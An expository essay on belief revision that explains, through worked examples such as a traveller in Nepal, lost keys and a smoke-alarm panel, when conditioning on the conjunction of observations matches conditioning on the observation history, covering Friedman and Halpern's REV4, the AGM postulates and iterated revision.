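# Conditioning on observations versus conditioning on their conjunction

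## What is the difference between a fact being true and its being observed?

An agent who observes a fact learns that it is true and also that she came to observe it. The usual rule for revising beliefs, in both logic and probability theory, uses only the first piece of information. It discards every possibility in which the fact is false and leaves the rest in the same order or proportion as before. Often the second piece of information makes no difference to the questions she cares about, but sometimes it reverses her conclusions.

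In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, the computer scientists Friedman and Halpern describe a traveller trekking in Nepal who does not expect to observe the weather in Boston. If she does observe that it is raining there, she may well have learned something about Nepal too, for instance that cable television is available. Her evidence about television in Nepal is the fact that she observed the rain, since the rain itself is unrelated to whether Nepal has television.

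Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Suppose her lodge has television with probability 0.1, it is raining in Boston with probability 0.3, and the two are independent. Television is her only source of news from Boston, and if the lodge has it, she will see whether it is raining there. There are four possibilities.

| Television | Boston | What she observes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
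| yes | rain | rain | 0.03 |
| yes | dry | no rain | 0.07 |
| no | rain | nothing | 0.27 |
| no | dry | nothing | 0.63 |

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true: Pr(A | B) = Pr(A ∩ B) / Pr(B), when Pr(B) > 0. Conditioning is the rule that an agent who learns B should adopt Pr(A | B) as her new probability for A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents it as a procedure in which the agent sets the probability of every possibility incompatible with B to zero, then scales up the other probabilities by a common factor until they sum to 1.

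Conditioning on rain in Boston leaves the first and third rows, whose probabilities sum to 0.30. The probability of television is then 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.1, the same as before. Conditioning on her observing rain leaves only the first row, so the probability of television is 0.03 / 0.03 = 1.

The second result would still be 1 if she watched the weather report only some of the time. If she watched half the time, for example, the calculation would be 0.015 / 0.015. But the result assumes that she can learn of the rain only from the report. Suppose she always watches when there is a television, but when it rains in Boston and the lodge has no television, a friend telephones to mention the rain one time in nine. The third row then contributes 0.27 / 9 = 0.03 to the cases in which she learns of the rain, and the probability of television after the observation is 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5.

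### Worlds, runs and accurate observations

Stating the difference in general requires separate terms for the facts and for what the agent sees of them. A *world* is a complete description of the facts the agent is reasoning about, excluding what she observes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains that a world in this sense specifies only the features that matter in the context. The traveller's example has four worlds, one for each combination of television and weather.

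An *observation* is a statement about the world that the agent learns by observing it. Her *observation history* is the sequence of observations she has made so far, ⟨o1, ..., om⟩, and the standard models assume that she forgets none of them. A *run* is a world w together with the observations made in it, which Grünwald and Halpern write as (w, ⟨o1, ..., on⟩) in *Updating Probabilities*. In the table, the first two columns describe a world and the first three describe a run. One world can belong to several runs. For example, if the traveller watches the weather only half the time, the world with television and rain belongs to two runs, one in which she observes the rain and one in which she does not.

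The *observation process*, or protocol, is the rule that determines which true facts the agent observes in each world. In the traveller's case, she sees the weather if she has television and observes nothing otherwise. The rule may also be random, as in the variant with the friend, where a call comes one time in nine. A probability distribution over runs combines the probability of each world with the probability of each history in that world.

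This way of writing runs assumes that the facts do not change while the agent is observing them. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks because, as Friedman and Halpern point out, only the truth of the statements has to stay fixed, and one can ensure this by putting dates into them. For example, "it is raining in Boston" can be true in the morning and false by evening, so one would instead write "it is raining in Boston at noon on 3 May", whose truth does not change. With undated statements, a traveller who saw rain and later saw sunshine would have an ordinary history whose two entries contradict each other.

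An observation is *accurate* if the agent makes it only when it is true. In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern describe an agent whose sensors are reliable, so she knows whatever she observes. They add that this assumption still allows for faulty instruments if we treat the reading as the observation and the quantity measured as a separate fact. For example, "the thermometer reads 20 degrees" is accurate even when the temperature is 15.

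If the traveller's observations are accurate, it is raining whenever she observes rain, but it can also rain without her observing it. Her observation in the example therefore gives her more information than the fact of rain alone, even with no errors or lies. For this reason, *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* distinguishes φ, which is about the world, from learn(φ), which is true at a moment when the agent observes φ. When observations are accurate, learn(φ) implies φ, but φ can be true without learn(φ).

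The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the rule of conditioning applies to an agent who becomes certain of a proposition "and no logically stronger proposition". The traveller who sees the weather report becomes certain that she observes rain, which is logically stronger than the proposition that it rains. Every run in which she observes rain is a run with rain, but the third row of the table is a run with rain that she does not observe. If she conditions only on the rain, she leaves out part of what she learned, and her answer is correct only when the missing part would not have changed it.

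The omission is easy to make because the usual motivation for conditioning seems to cover both facts and observations. According to the encyclopedia's entry on Bayesian epistemology, evidence that is true in two possibilities cannot by itself distinguish them, so it seems that it should leave their ratio unchanged. This is right for the fact of rain, since rain with television and rain without it stand at 1 to 9 both before and after conditioning. But the evidence "I observed rain" is true in only one of these two cases. The argument also holds for observations if we apply it to runs instead of worlds.

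### The same example without probabilities

Much of the work on belief change concerns full belief, where an agent either takes a statement to be true or does not. High probability is an awkward substitute for full belief. Suppose believing something meant giving it a probability above 0.65. Before any news arrives, the traveller would then believe that Boston is dry (0.7) and that the lodge has no television (0.9), but not that both are true (0.63).

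Plausibility rankings avoid the problem. A ranking gives each world a whole number, or infinity, for how surprising it would be, with 0 meaning unsurprising. At least one world must have rank 0, and a set of worlds takes the rank of its lowest-ranked member. The agent believes a statement if it is true in all the worlds ranked 0. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, show that these beliefs are always consistent and include all their logical consequences. So if the agent believes two statements, she also believes their conjunction.

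Friedman and Halpern use such an ordering to diagnose an electronic circuit. Component failures are rare and independent, so a set of faults is ranked as less plausible the more broken components it contains. Suppose the test results are compatible with a fault in component 1, a fault in component 3, or simultaneous faults in components 2 and 7. The agent then believes that exactly one of components 1 and 3 is broken, and she sets aside the double fault because it is less plausible than either single fault.

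Rankings can be conditioned much as probabilities can. To condition a ranking on A, the agent discards the worlds in which A is false and lowers the ranks of the others by the same amount, so that the lowest is again 0. If κ denotes rank, then κ(B | A) = κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A). This preserves the differences in rank among the remaining worlds, just as ordinary conditioning preserves ratios of probability. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, regard this as the sense in which conditioning changes an agent's opinions as little as possible. They treat probabilities and rankings as two instances of a plausibility measure, a more general notion that requires little more than that a set be at least as plausible as any of its subsets.

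For the traveller, let the two worlds without television have rank 0 and the two worlds with television have rank 1. Rain in Boston is not surprising, so the weather does not affect the ranks. At first she believes that there is no television and has no belief about the weather, since it rains in only one of the two worlds of rank 0.

- Given that it rains, two worlds remain: rain without television at rank 0 and rain with television at rank 1. She still believes that there is no television.
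- Having observed that it rains, she has only one run left, the one with television. Its rank drops from 1 to 0, and she believes that there is television.

If a telephone call from the friend would be a surprise of rank 1, then the run in which she hears of the rain without television also has rank 1. The two explanations tie, so she suspends judgement. If the call would be a surprise of rank 2, television is the less surprising explanation, so she believes it.

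### Replacing the history by a conjunction

The conjunction of the agent's observations, o1 ∧ ... ∧ om, is the statement that all the observed facts are true. It leaves out the order of the observations, any repetitions, and the fact that the agent observed these truths but not others. When can she still replace ⟨o1, ..., om⟩ with o1 ∧ ... ∧ om?

Replacing the history of observations with their conjunction is safe if it never changes how hypotheses compare. The *no-extra-information condition* says that, for any two hypotheses φ and ψ about the world, φ is at least as plausible as ψ given the history exactly when it is at least as plausible given the conjunction. Friedman and Halpern's version for plausibility orderings is called REV4, and the closest relative in statistics is a condition on probabilities called coarsening at random. The condition fails in the original version of the traveller's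 case, because moving from the conjunction to the history reverses which of "there is television" and "there is no television" is more plausible. That case has only one observation, so the conjunction is just the statement that it rains, and the failure cannot come from combining several facts.

The full history is available and conditioning on it gives the right answer, but people make the replacement partly because of the number of possibilities involved. Grünwald and Halpern consider a computer system that has to work out which of 100 people have a certain disease. A world specifies who is ill and who is not, so there are 2^100 worlds, or about 10^30. The system starts by treating all of them as equally likely and then receives true statements such as "at least 7 people have the disease" or "individual i is sick or individual j is healthy". Ordinary conditioning on worlds removes those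 in which a statement is false and leaves the rest equally likely. The second statement alone, for example, leaves three of the four combinations for i and j. Individual i is sick in two of them, so the probability that i is sick rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

In the space of runs, the system would also have to represent what its informant might have reported instead. Suppose the informant knows 500 statements that are true in a given world and makes ten of them in some order. That one world then belongs to about 10^27 runs, each of which needs its own probability. This adds to a problem that is already large when the system works only with worlds. No system can list 10^30 worlds, and Grünwald and Halpern note that even checking which ones fit everything the system has heard may be hard.

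The other reason is ignorance of the observation process. To condition on a report that "individual i is sick or individual j is healthy", the system needs to know how likely the informant was to choose that sentence in each world where it is true. The medical facts don't determine this. Grünwald and Halpern observe that sometimes even the set of possible histories is unclear, and that an agent may not discover that she needs the larger space until the observation has arrived. For example, few people leaving for Nepal have considered how weather reports from Boston would reach them.

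The traveller could make a reasonable estimate of the chance of rain in Boston from weather records, but she has no comparable records of how often such news reaches a lodge without television. After the observation, her probability that the lodge has television is 1 if she takes the chance of hearing the news without one to be zero, and 0.5 if she takes it to be one in nine. If she conditions on the rain alone, she doesn't need to estimate that chance, and her answer is 0.1 in both cases.

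## What exactly must hold for the two comparisons to agree?

The traveller in Nepal gets opposite answers about television depending on whether she conditions on the rain or on the fact that she observed it. In 1999, Friedman and Halpern stated a condition that rules out such reversals. The condition is REV4, the last of their four assumptions about an agent who revises her beliefs.

REV4 compares sets of runs. Let R[φ; o1, ..., om] be the set of runs in which φ is true and the agent's history is ⟨o1, ..., om⟩, and let R[φ] be the set of runs in which φ is true, whatever she observes. Let Pl be her prior plausibility over runs, before she has observed anything. REV4 then requires, for all statements φ and ψ about the world and for every history, that

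Pl(R[φ; o1, ..., om]) ≥ Pl(R[ψ; o1, ..., om])

if and only if

Pl(R[φ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om]) ≥ Pl(R[ψ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om]).

This is the no-extra-information condition stated in terms of runs. The upper line covers only runs in which the agent made these observations, while the lower line covers every run in which the observed statements are true, including runs in which she observed something else.

In the traveller's case, φ is "there is television", ψ is "there is no television", and rain is the only observation. The upper line is then true and the lower line is false.

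### The setting

As before, learn(φ) is distinct from φ, the agent's observations are accurate, and she forgets none of them. She observes one statement about the world at each step, so she always knows how many steps have passed. Friedman and Halpern treat noticing nothing as observing a trivially true statement. She changes her beliefs only by conditioning her prior over runs on her history.

The first three numbered assumptions concern the facts and the prior:

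- REV1: the facts do not change in the course of a run. Since observations are also accurate, everything in a history is true at once, and the conjunction is never contradictory.
- REV2: the prior is a ranking. Any two sets of runs are comparable, and the union of two sets is as plausible as the more plausible of them.
- REV3: every consistent statement about the world is more plausible than ⊥, the value that the prior gives to the empty set.

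None of these restricts how the observations depend on the facts. The traveller's ranking satisfies all three and still violates REV4.

### What the condition implies for belief

An agent believes ψ when she finds it more plausible than ¬ψ. After the history ⟨o1, ..., om⟩ she considers only the runs with that history, so she believes ψ exactly when

Pl(R[ψ; o1, ..., om]) > Pl(R[¬ψ; o1, ..., om]).

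One set is more plausible than another when ≥ holds in one direction and fails in the other. Applying REV4 once in each direction gives the equivalent comparison

Pl(R[ψ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om]) > Pl(R[¬ψ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om]).

If o1 ∧ ... ∧ om is consistent, this is how Friedman and Halpern define believing ψ conditional on it before any observation. So the agent believes ψ after the observations exactly when she initially believed ψ conditional on their conjunction.

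An agent who satisfies REV4 can therefore work out from her ranking of worlds alone what she would believe after any history. The order, repetition and grouping of her observations make no difference. The histories ⟨p, q⟩, ⟨q, p, p⟩ and ⟨p ∧ q⟩ have logically equivalent conjunctions, so they all lead to the same beliefs.

### A ranking that satisfies the condition

We can easily build such a prior from any ranking κ that gives every world a finite rank. For each world w, we include one run for every sequence of statements that are all true in w, and give each of these runs the rank κ(w). Friedman and Halpern use this construction in one of their proofs.

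The set R[φ; o1, ..., om] contains a run from a world exactly when φ and all the observed statements are true in that world, and the run has the world's rank. The rank of the set is therefore the lowest κ(w) among the worlds where φ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om is true. The set R[φ ∧ o1 ∧ ... ∧ om] contains more runs, but they come from the same worlds and have the same ranks, so its lowest rank is the same. The two lines of REV4 then compare the same two numbers.

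A case with three worlds is small enough to check in full. Suppose someone has lost her keys, which are at home (rank 0), at the office (rank 1) or in the car (rank 2). Up to logical equivalence, there are seven consistent statements about where the keys are, and each is a possible observation. The table gives the rank of each run with a single observation. A dash means the statement is false in that world, so there is no such run.

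| Observation | Home | Office | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing new | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| not in the car | 0 | 1 | – |
| not at the office | 0 | – | 2 |
| not at home | – | 1 | 2 |
| at home | 0 | – | – |
| at the office | – | 1 | – |
| in the car | – | – | 2 |

Every row repeats the original ranks wherever the statement is true, so comparisons within a row agree with comparisons conditional on the statement itself. If she observes that the keys are not at home, the office has rank 1 and the car has rank 2. She lowers both ranks by 1 and believes that the keys are at the office, as she already did conditional on their not being at home. If she then observes that they are not at the office, only the car remains. The 48 runs with two observations follow the same pattern, with a dash wherever either statement is false.

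Changing a single entry can break the condition. Suppose a colleague who had seen the keys at the office would say so, and that if they are there, hearing from him only that they are not at home would be a surprise of rank 3. The office entry in the fourth row then rises from 1 to 4, and the car, at 2, becomes the more plausible place. If the report would be equally surprising with the keys in the car, the entries are 4 and 5, and the office remains more plausible.

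The order also stays the same when the report would be surprising only if the keys were in the car, which gives entries of 1 and 5. She is now much more confident that the keys are in the office than the bare fact would have made her. REV4 allows this because it concerns only the order of the hypotheses, not the distance between them. An observation can therefore carry extra information that affects this distance without violating the condition.

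In another respect, REV4 is stricter than agreement about beliefs. Suppose the entries in the top row were 0, 3 and 2. After hearing nothing, she would still believe that the keys were at home, but the office and the car would have swapped places, which REV4 forbids. The swap could change what she believes later, when she learns that the keys are not at home.

In *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern study agents for whom the plausibility of an observation depends only on the state of the world. They rank a run by adding the rank of its world to the surprise of making each observation in that world. In these terms, the construction gives each statement a surprise of 0 in every world where it is true. This is possible because a ranking can give rank 0 to many incompatible alternatives. For example, four of the seven statements are true when the keys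 are at home, and observing any one of them has surprise 0, even though she observes only one at a time.

Boutilier and colleagues arrive at the same zeros when they look for assumptions that recover the standard theory of belief revision. They treat each observation as the result of an experiment that returns either φ or ¬φ. They need the observations to be accurate and all experiments to be highly and equally likely. They do not find even the weaker assumption, that an experiment is equally likely in every state of the world, very natural.

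### Statements that the agent cannot observe

REV4 requires both that observations carry no information that would reorder the hypotheses and that the agent be able to observe every consistent statement.

The requirement that everything be observable follows from REV3 and REV4 together. Suppose φ ∧ o is consistent. By REV3, R[φ ∧ o] is more plausible than the empty set. By REV4, R[φ; o] is also more plausible than the empty set, so there is a run in which φ is true and the agent observes o. Now let φ be a complete description of some world in which o is true. Then the agent must be able to observe o in that very world.

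REV4 also applies to trivially true statements, so in every world it must be possible for the traveller to observe nothing. The example violates this too, because she always sees the weather if the lodge has television, so hearing nothing from Boston tells her that the lodge has no television.

The circuit from the previous section shows how easily observability fails. The agent sets the values on the input lines, reads the output lines and compares them with what a working circuit would produce. Her observations are statements about lines, such as "line 1 is high and line 3 is low". She never directly observes that component 1 is faulty, even if it is. If f1 is the statement that component 1 is faulty, then R[f1] is more plausible than ⊥, but no run has the history ⟨f1⟩. Friedman and Halpern point out that a doctor reasoning about a disease and a chess player reasoning about an opponent's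 plan are in the same position.

The circuit also violates REV1, since the values on the lines change from one test to the next. Friedman and Halpern remove this problem by dropping the lines from the language and replacing each test result with the statement about faults that it supports. For example, two components in series should each pass a signal on unchanged, but a faulty one may produce any output. If the input is 1 and the output is 0, the agent observes "component 1 or component 2 is faulty". If the output is 1, she observes only a trivial truth, because a fault need not show in every test. She can never observe that component 1 is faulty, or that it works. This version satisfies REV1 because its facts are fixed, but it still violates REV4.

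For such cases Friedman and Halpern offer a weaker condition, REV4′, which drops observability. They describe it as requiring that an observation give no additional information, provided that the agent can make it. The circuit satisfies REV4′ because their prior ranks runs only by the number of faulty components. When the two-component circuit gives the wrong output, each single fault has rank 1 and the double fault has rank 2, the same ranks they have given the statement that at least one component is faulty.

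This result depends on a prior under which it is unsurprising for a fault to show up in a test and equally unsurprising for it not to. If a fault in component 1 nearly always showed up and a fault in component 2 rarely did, a correct output would make a fault in component 1 less plausible than a fault in component 2, even though the corresponding statement excludes nothing. REV4′ would also fail in this case.

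The formula for REV4′ is weaker than the description. It restricts REV4 to cases in which Pl(R[φ; o1, ..., om]) is above the minimum, so the restriction applies to φ and not to the history. Suppose the traveller found a television and no television equally plausible, and could observe rain only if there was a television. Any φ that meets the restriction is true in the world with television and rain. No rainy world is more plausible than that one, so φ is at least as plausible as any ψ on both lines of REV4, and the formula holds. But conditional on rain, she had no opinion about whether there was a television, and after observing rain she believes there is one.

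To match the description, the restriction should be that the history itself can occur: Pl(R[true; o1, ..., om]) > ⊥, where "true" stands for a trivially true statement. The derivation about belief then works for every such history. The circuit still satisfies the condition, but the traveller's new example does not.

Dropping observability helps with statements the agent can never observe, but not with those she can observe to be true in some worlds and not in others. In another of Friedman and Halpern's examples, a woman is often outdoors and hardly ever in the basement, where her children tend to leave the light on. "I am outdoors and the basement light is on" is therefore more plausible than "I am in the basement and the basement light is on". But if she observes that the light is on, the basement is the more plausible place, and she may be unable to see the light from outdoors at all.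 This example violates REV4′ as well as REV4.

### Why the condition seems obvious

People often think of an observation as a clear view of a fact, which assumes both that the observation is accurate and that what the agent gets to observe does not depend on the facts she is reasoning about. The woman in the basement sees the light accurately, but she sees it only because of where she is standing, which is what she is reasoning about. According to Friedman and Halpern, REV4 essentially treats the observation as a random choice among all the statements consistent with the state of the world, which they consider unreasonable in most domains.

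Another motive for the condition is the idea that new information should change an agent's opinions as little as possible. This supports the condition only if she should preserve the order of worlds, but she could equally well preserve the order of runs. Friedman and Halpern show that an agent with perfect memory who conditions a prior over runs never changes the relative plausibility of two sets of runs unless her new knowledge is incompatible with one of them. The traveller who concludes that there is television meets this standard, because she hasn't reordered any of the runs that remain. Minimal change is therefore a reason to condition, but it doesn't settle whether to condition on the fact or on the observation.

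Once someone knows a fact, it is certain for her however she learned it. But how she learned it can still matter for other hypotheses, if they have a bearing on how the fact reaches her. Suppose the television weather report always gives rain and cold in a single statement, while the traveller's friend telephones with one piece of news at a time. Then the history ⟨rain ∧ cold⟩ is evidence that the traveller heard the news from television, and the history ⟨rain, cold⟩ is evidence that she heard it from her friend, even though she knows the same facts about Boston in both cases.

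In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern present the equivalence of these two histories as a consequence of treating observations as knowledge, but it also requires REV4. The traveller's observations are knowledge in their sense, since they are accurate and she is certain of them, yet the two histories lead her to different conclusions.

The usual notation for belief revision makes the same assumption easy to overlook. K ∗ φ denotes the beliefs of an agent who starts with the set of beliefs K and then learns φ. Friedman and Halpern object that this notation suggests that only her existing beliefs and what she learns matter, and that φ can be any formula. It doesn't represent how she learned φ, or indicate when φ is something she could never observe.

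## Do the standard rules of belief revision presuppose the condition?

The notation K ∗ φ belongs to AGM, the standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The agent's initial belief set K contains all its logical consequences. The first two of the theory's eight postulates require K ∗ φ to contain its logical consequences (R1) and φ itself (R2). R3 and R4 together require the agent to simply add φ to K if the two are compatible. R5 requires her new beliefs to be consistent unless φ is a contradiction, and R6 requires logically equivalent statements to lead to the same beliefs.

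The last two postulates compare learning φ with learning φ ∧ ψ. If Cl(S) is the set of all logical consequences of S, they are:

- R7: K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ Cl(K ∗ φ ∪ {ψ}).
- R8: if ¬ψ is not in K ∗ φ, then Cl(K ∗ φ ∪ {ψ}) ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ).

So if ψ is compatible with what she would believe after learning φ, learning φ ∧ ψ has the same effect as learning φ and then adding ψ.

The traveller in Nepal already violates R4. Rain in Boston is compatible with her initial beliefs, so R4 requires her to go on believing that the lodge has no television, but after observing the rain she believes that it has one. The conflict depends on her initial beliefs, since R4 would not have limited what she concluded from the rain if she had believed that Boston was dry.

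### Two observations that no ranking of worlds can explain

Friedman and Halpern give an example that violates the postulates no matter what the agent initially believes. In it, the agent observes p1 only if p2 and q are also true, and observes p1 ∧ p2 only if q is false.

Let p1 be "there is smoke on the first floor", p2 "there is smoke on the second floor" and q "the sprinklers work". Suppose an alarm panel stays blank unless there is smoke on both floors. When there is, it shows only the first floor if the sprinklers work, and both floors if they have failed. The displays are accurate, and any combination of p1, p2 and q is possible. An agent who knows how the panel works will believe p2 and q when she sees only the first floor, and ¬q when she sees both floors.

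We can check this against the postulates in three steps:

1. After observing p1 she already believes p2, so adding p2 changes nothing: Cl(K ∗ p1 ∪ {p2}) = K ∗ p1.
2. By R7, K ∗ (p1 ∧ p2) ⊆ K ∗ p1. Whatever she believes after observing p1 ∧ p2, she must also believe after observing p1.
3. After observing p1 she believes q, and by R5 her beliefs are consistent, so she does not believe ¬q. By step 2, she may not believe ¬q after observing p1 ∧ p2 either. But she does.

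Friedman and Halpern draw a stronger conclusion from R7, that she must believe q after observing p1 ∧ p2. This does not follow, because R7 only limits what she may believe. An agent with no opinion about the sprinklers after observing p1 ∧ p2 would satisfy R7. The stronger conclusion requires R8. K ∗ p1 is consistent and contains p2, so it does not contain ¬p2, and R8 therefore gives K ∗ p1 ⊆ K ∗ (p1 ∧ p2). Since q is in K ∗ p1, it is also in K ∗ (p1 ∧ p2). The error does not affect the example, which violates both postulates.

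If p2 and q are true in all the most plausible worlds with smoke on the first floor, then those worlds are also the most plausible ones with smoke on both floors. An agent who used a single plausibility ranking of worlds for both displays would therefore believe after either display that the sprinklers work. REV4 requires both of her reactions to fit one such ranking, so the panel violates it under every prior. Replacing REV4 with REV4′ does not help, because she can observe both displays.

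### What the condition guarantees

In 1988 Adam Grove proved that AGM revision is equivalent to ranking worlds and letting K ∗ φ contain the statements true in all the lowest-ranked worlds where φ is true. Under REV4, an agent's beliefs after observing φ depend on her ranking in this way.

Friedman and Halpern use this to prove a correspondence between AGM operators and systems that satisfy REV1 to REV4. In any such system, some AGM operator gives the agent's beliefs after any first observation. Conversely, for every AGM operator ∗ and every consistent K, there is such a system in which the agent starts with K and believes K ∗ φ after observing φ.

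Friedman and Halpern extend the first result to later observations. After the history ⟨φ1, ..., φk⟩, some AGM operator describes the agent's next step for every φ that is consistent with φ1 ∧ ... ∧ φk. This restriction is unavoidable. No run contains a contradictory history, and by their convention an agent with an impossible history believes everything, which R5 forbids when the latest observation is itself consistent.

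The same convention explains why, if we weaken REV4 to REV4′, the first result holds only for statements that the agent can observe. In the circuit example, the agent revises her beliefs by "component 1 or component 2 is faulty" just as AGM requires. But she can never observe "component 1 is faulty", so the system does not supply a sensible value for K ∗ f1, although AGM requires one.

REV4 is thus sufficient but not necessary for AGM revision. In the lost keys example, the colleague's report that the keys are not at home violates REV4 in the variant where it leads the agent to believe that they are in the car and not at the office. Yet a different ranking, with home at 0, the car at 1 and the office at 2, gives exactly the beliefs she ends up with after each of the seven possible observations, so by Grove's theorem her revisions satisfy all eight AGM postulates.

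K does not include where she thought the keys would be if they were not at home, so the postulates do not restrict that change of mind. They presuppose only that a single ranking of worlds accounts for her beliefs after every observation, and REV4 adds that this must be the ranking she started with. In the alarm panel example, no ranking meets even the first requirement.

### One observation after another

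A belief set does not record how firmly the agent holds each belief, which matters once she makes a second observation. In Friedman and Halpern's example, p ∧ q has rank 0, ¬p ∧ q rank 1, p ∧ ¬q rank 2 and ¬p ∧ ¬q rank 3. The agent believes p and q. If she observes ¬p ∨ ¬q, she gives up p and keeps q. If she first observes p, her belief set stays the same, since she already believed p, but she now knows p. When she then observes ¬p ∨ ¬q, she keeps p and gives up q. The belief set and the new observation are the same in both cases but the results differ, so no function of the belief set and the observation can describe both revisions.

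Friedman and Halpern therefore apply revision to an epistemic state E, which includes the observation history, and write Bel(E) for the beliefs that go with it. The eight postulates carry over as R1′ to R8′. Systems that satisfy REV1 to REV4 also satisfy a ninth:

- R9′: if φ ∧ ψ is consistent, then Bel(E ∗ φ ∗ ψ) = Bel(E ∗ (φ ∧ ψ)).

Observing φ and then ψ must leave the agent with the same beliefs as observing φ ∧ ψ. Friedman and Halpern also prove a converse. If a rule assigns a belief set to every sequence of observations, starts from consistent beliefs and satisfies R1′ to R9′, then some system satisfying REV1 to REV4 gives the same beliefs after every history that can occur in that system.

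If ψ is compatible with what she believes after observing φ, the AGM postulates already imply the equation. R9′ adds something only when ψ is compatible with φ but contradicts what she believes after observing φ, as ¬p ∨ ¬q did after she observed p.

Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed in 1996, satisfies AGM at each step but not R9′. When the agent learns φ, she moves the most plausible φ-worlds to the front of her ranking and leaves the order of the others unchanged. Friedman and Halpern test it with a story from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. We see a strange animal that looks like a bird and believe it is one. Looking closer, we see that it is red. An expert then tells us it is a mammal, not a bird.

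Suppose the agent has no initial opinion about the colour. If she uses natural revision or conditioning, her ranks change as follows, where a dash marks a world she has ruled out.

| World | At first | Natural: "red" | Natural: then "not a bird" | Conditioning: "red" | Conditioning: then "not a bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bird | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| bird of another colour | 0 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
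| red non-bird | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| non-bird of another colour | 1 | 2 | 0 | – | – |

With natural revision, she ends up with no opinion about the colour, although she has seen that the animal is red and nobody has disputed it. This happens because seeing red promoted only the red bird and left the two kinds of non-bird tied. If she had learned "red and not a bird" in one step from her initial ranking, she would have moved only the red non-bird to the front and believed that the animal was red. The two routes give different beliefs, which R9′ forbids.

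The result can be worse. If she had initially ranked the red non-bird at 2 and the other non-bird at 1, natural revision would have led her to believe that the animal was not red.

Darwiche and Pearl proposed four further postulates. In terms of rankings, these require that learning φ leave unchanged the order among the φ-worlds and the order among the other worlds. Natural revision satisfies all four, so they do not prevent the loss of "red". Darwiche and Pearl also proposed an operator. If the agent already believes φ, she changes nothing. Otherwise she shifts the φ-worlds and the other worlds as two blocks, so that the best φ-world has rank 0 and the best of the others has rank 1. This gives the right answer about the animal, since after both observations the red non-bird has rank 0 and the other non-bird has rank 1. But it fails in the case of p and q. She already believes p, so observing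 p changes nothing, and when she then observes ¬p ∨ ¬q she gives up p, even though she has just observed it.

Daniel Lehmann's 1995 postulates for sequences of observations build in the same behaviour. Postulate I4 requires that observing something the agent already believes make no difference to any of her later beliefs. Friedman and Halpern reject it when observations count as knowledge, because the observation then turns a belief she might give up into one she cannot. But they accept the weaker principle that observing something she already knows makes no difference.

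### Streams of true statements

Researchers have also studied natural revision, often called minimal revision, as a way of finding the truth. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who receives an endless stream of true observations, in which every true statement she can observe eventually appears. She succeeds if, from some point on, she finds the actual world more plausible than any other.

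One of their examples has three worlds and two statements, p and q, that she can observe. Only p is true in the first world, only q in the second, and both in the third. She can never observe that either is false. If the first world is actual, she will observe only p, so she can settle on that world only if she ranked it ahead of the third from the start. For the same reason, she must rank the second world ahead of the third.

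Conditioning then works in every case. If both statements are true, p rules out the second world and q rules out the first, leaving only the third. Under natural revision, however, each observation of p moves the first world to the front and each observation of q moves the second, so the third never gets there. Observing p ∧ q, which is true only in the third world, would have moved it to the front immediately. The agent therefore misses the truth because she violates R9′.

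Baccini and colleagues prove that minimal revision does succeed whenever finitely many observations are enough to single out each world. The agent can start by treating all the worlds as equally plausible. The actual world then always remains among the most plausible, so no true observation contradicts her beliefs. In that situation, the AGM postulates make a series of observations equivalent to its conjunction even without R9′.

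An agent who succeeds by conditioning in this model uses only the truth of what she observes and ignores how the process selected it. This works because the process eventually presents every true statement that she can observe. A misleading order may lead her to wrong conclusions along the way, but it does not stop her from settling on the actual world. An agent watching the alarm panel has no such guarantee, because the panel never displays anything about the sprinklers.

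The comparison changes when Baccini and colleagues allow finitely many false observations, each corrected by a later one. Conditioning then fails for every prior, because a single error permanently eliminates the actual world. Minimal revision can fail too. Suppose p is true and q is false, the agent finds all four combinations of truth values equally plausible, and she observes q, ¬p, p and then ¬q forever. When she observes p, she already ranks both worlds where q is true above the other two, so she promotes only the world where p and q are both true. The two worlds where q is false stay tied, and she never forms a lasting opinion about p.

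If lexicographic revision would succeed from a given prior without errors, it also succeeds from that prior on such streams. When the agent learns φ, she moves all the φ-worlds ahead of all the others and keeps the order within each group. She therefore believes p and ¬q at the end of the example. This method also satisfies R9′, because after she learns φ and then ψ, the worlds where both are true come first, in their original order.

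### When the facts change

AGM revision is meant for facts that stay the same. In 1991 Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed a different operation, update, for an agent who learns that something has changed. If she believed a table was in Office 1 and learns that it is in Office 2, with update she concludes that someone moved it, whereas with revision she would conclude that she had been mistaken. To update, she takes each world she considered possible, finds the most plausible change that would make the new statement true there, and considers all the resulting worlds possible.

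Friedman and Halpern show that update relies on a version of REV4 for changing facts, which they call UPD4. Let R[φ0, ..., φm+1; o1, ..., om] be the set of runs in which each φi is true at time i and the agent observes o1, ..., om. UPD4 requires that

Pl(R[φ0, ..., φm+1; o1, ..., om]) ≥ Pl(R[ψ0, ..., ψm+1; o1, ..., om])

if and only if

Pl(R[φ0, φ1 ∧ o1, ..., φm ∧ om, φm+1]) ≥ Pl(R[ψ0, ψ1 ∧ o1, ..., ψm ∧ om, ψm+1]).

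So an observation at time i may count only as information that the observed statement was true then. UPD4 is equivalent to REV4 if the facts never change. UPD4 and three assumptions about the language and the prior together yield exactly the operations that satisfy Katsuno and Mendelzon's eight postulates.

If we date every statement in a system that satisfies UPD4, the resulting system satisfies REV1 and REV4′. It does not satisfy REV4 itself, because at time 1 the agent cannot observe what will be true at time 2.

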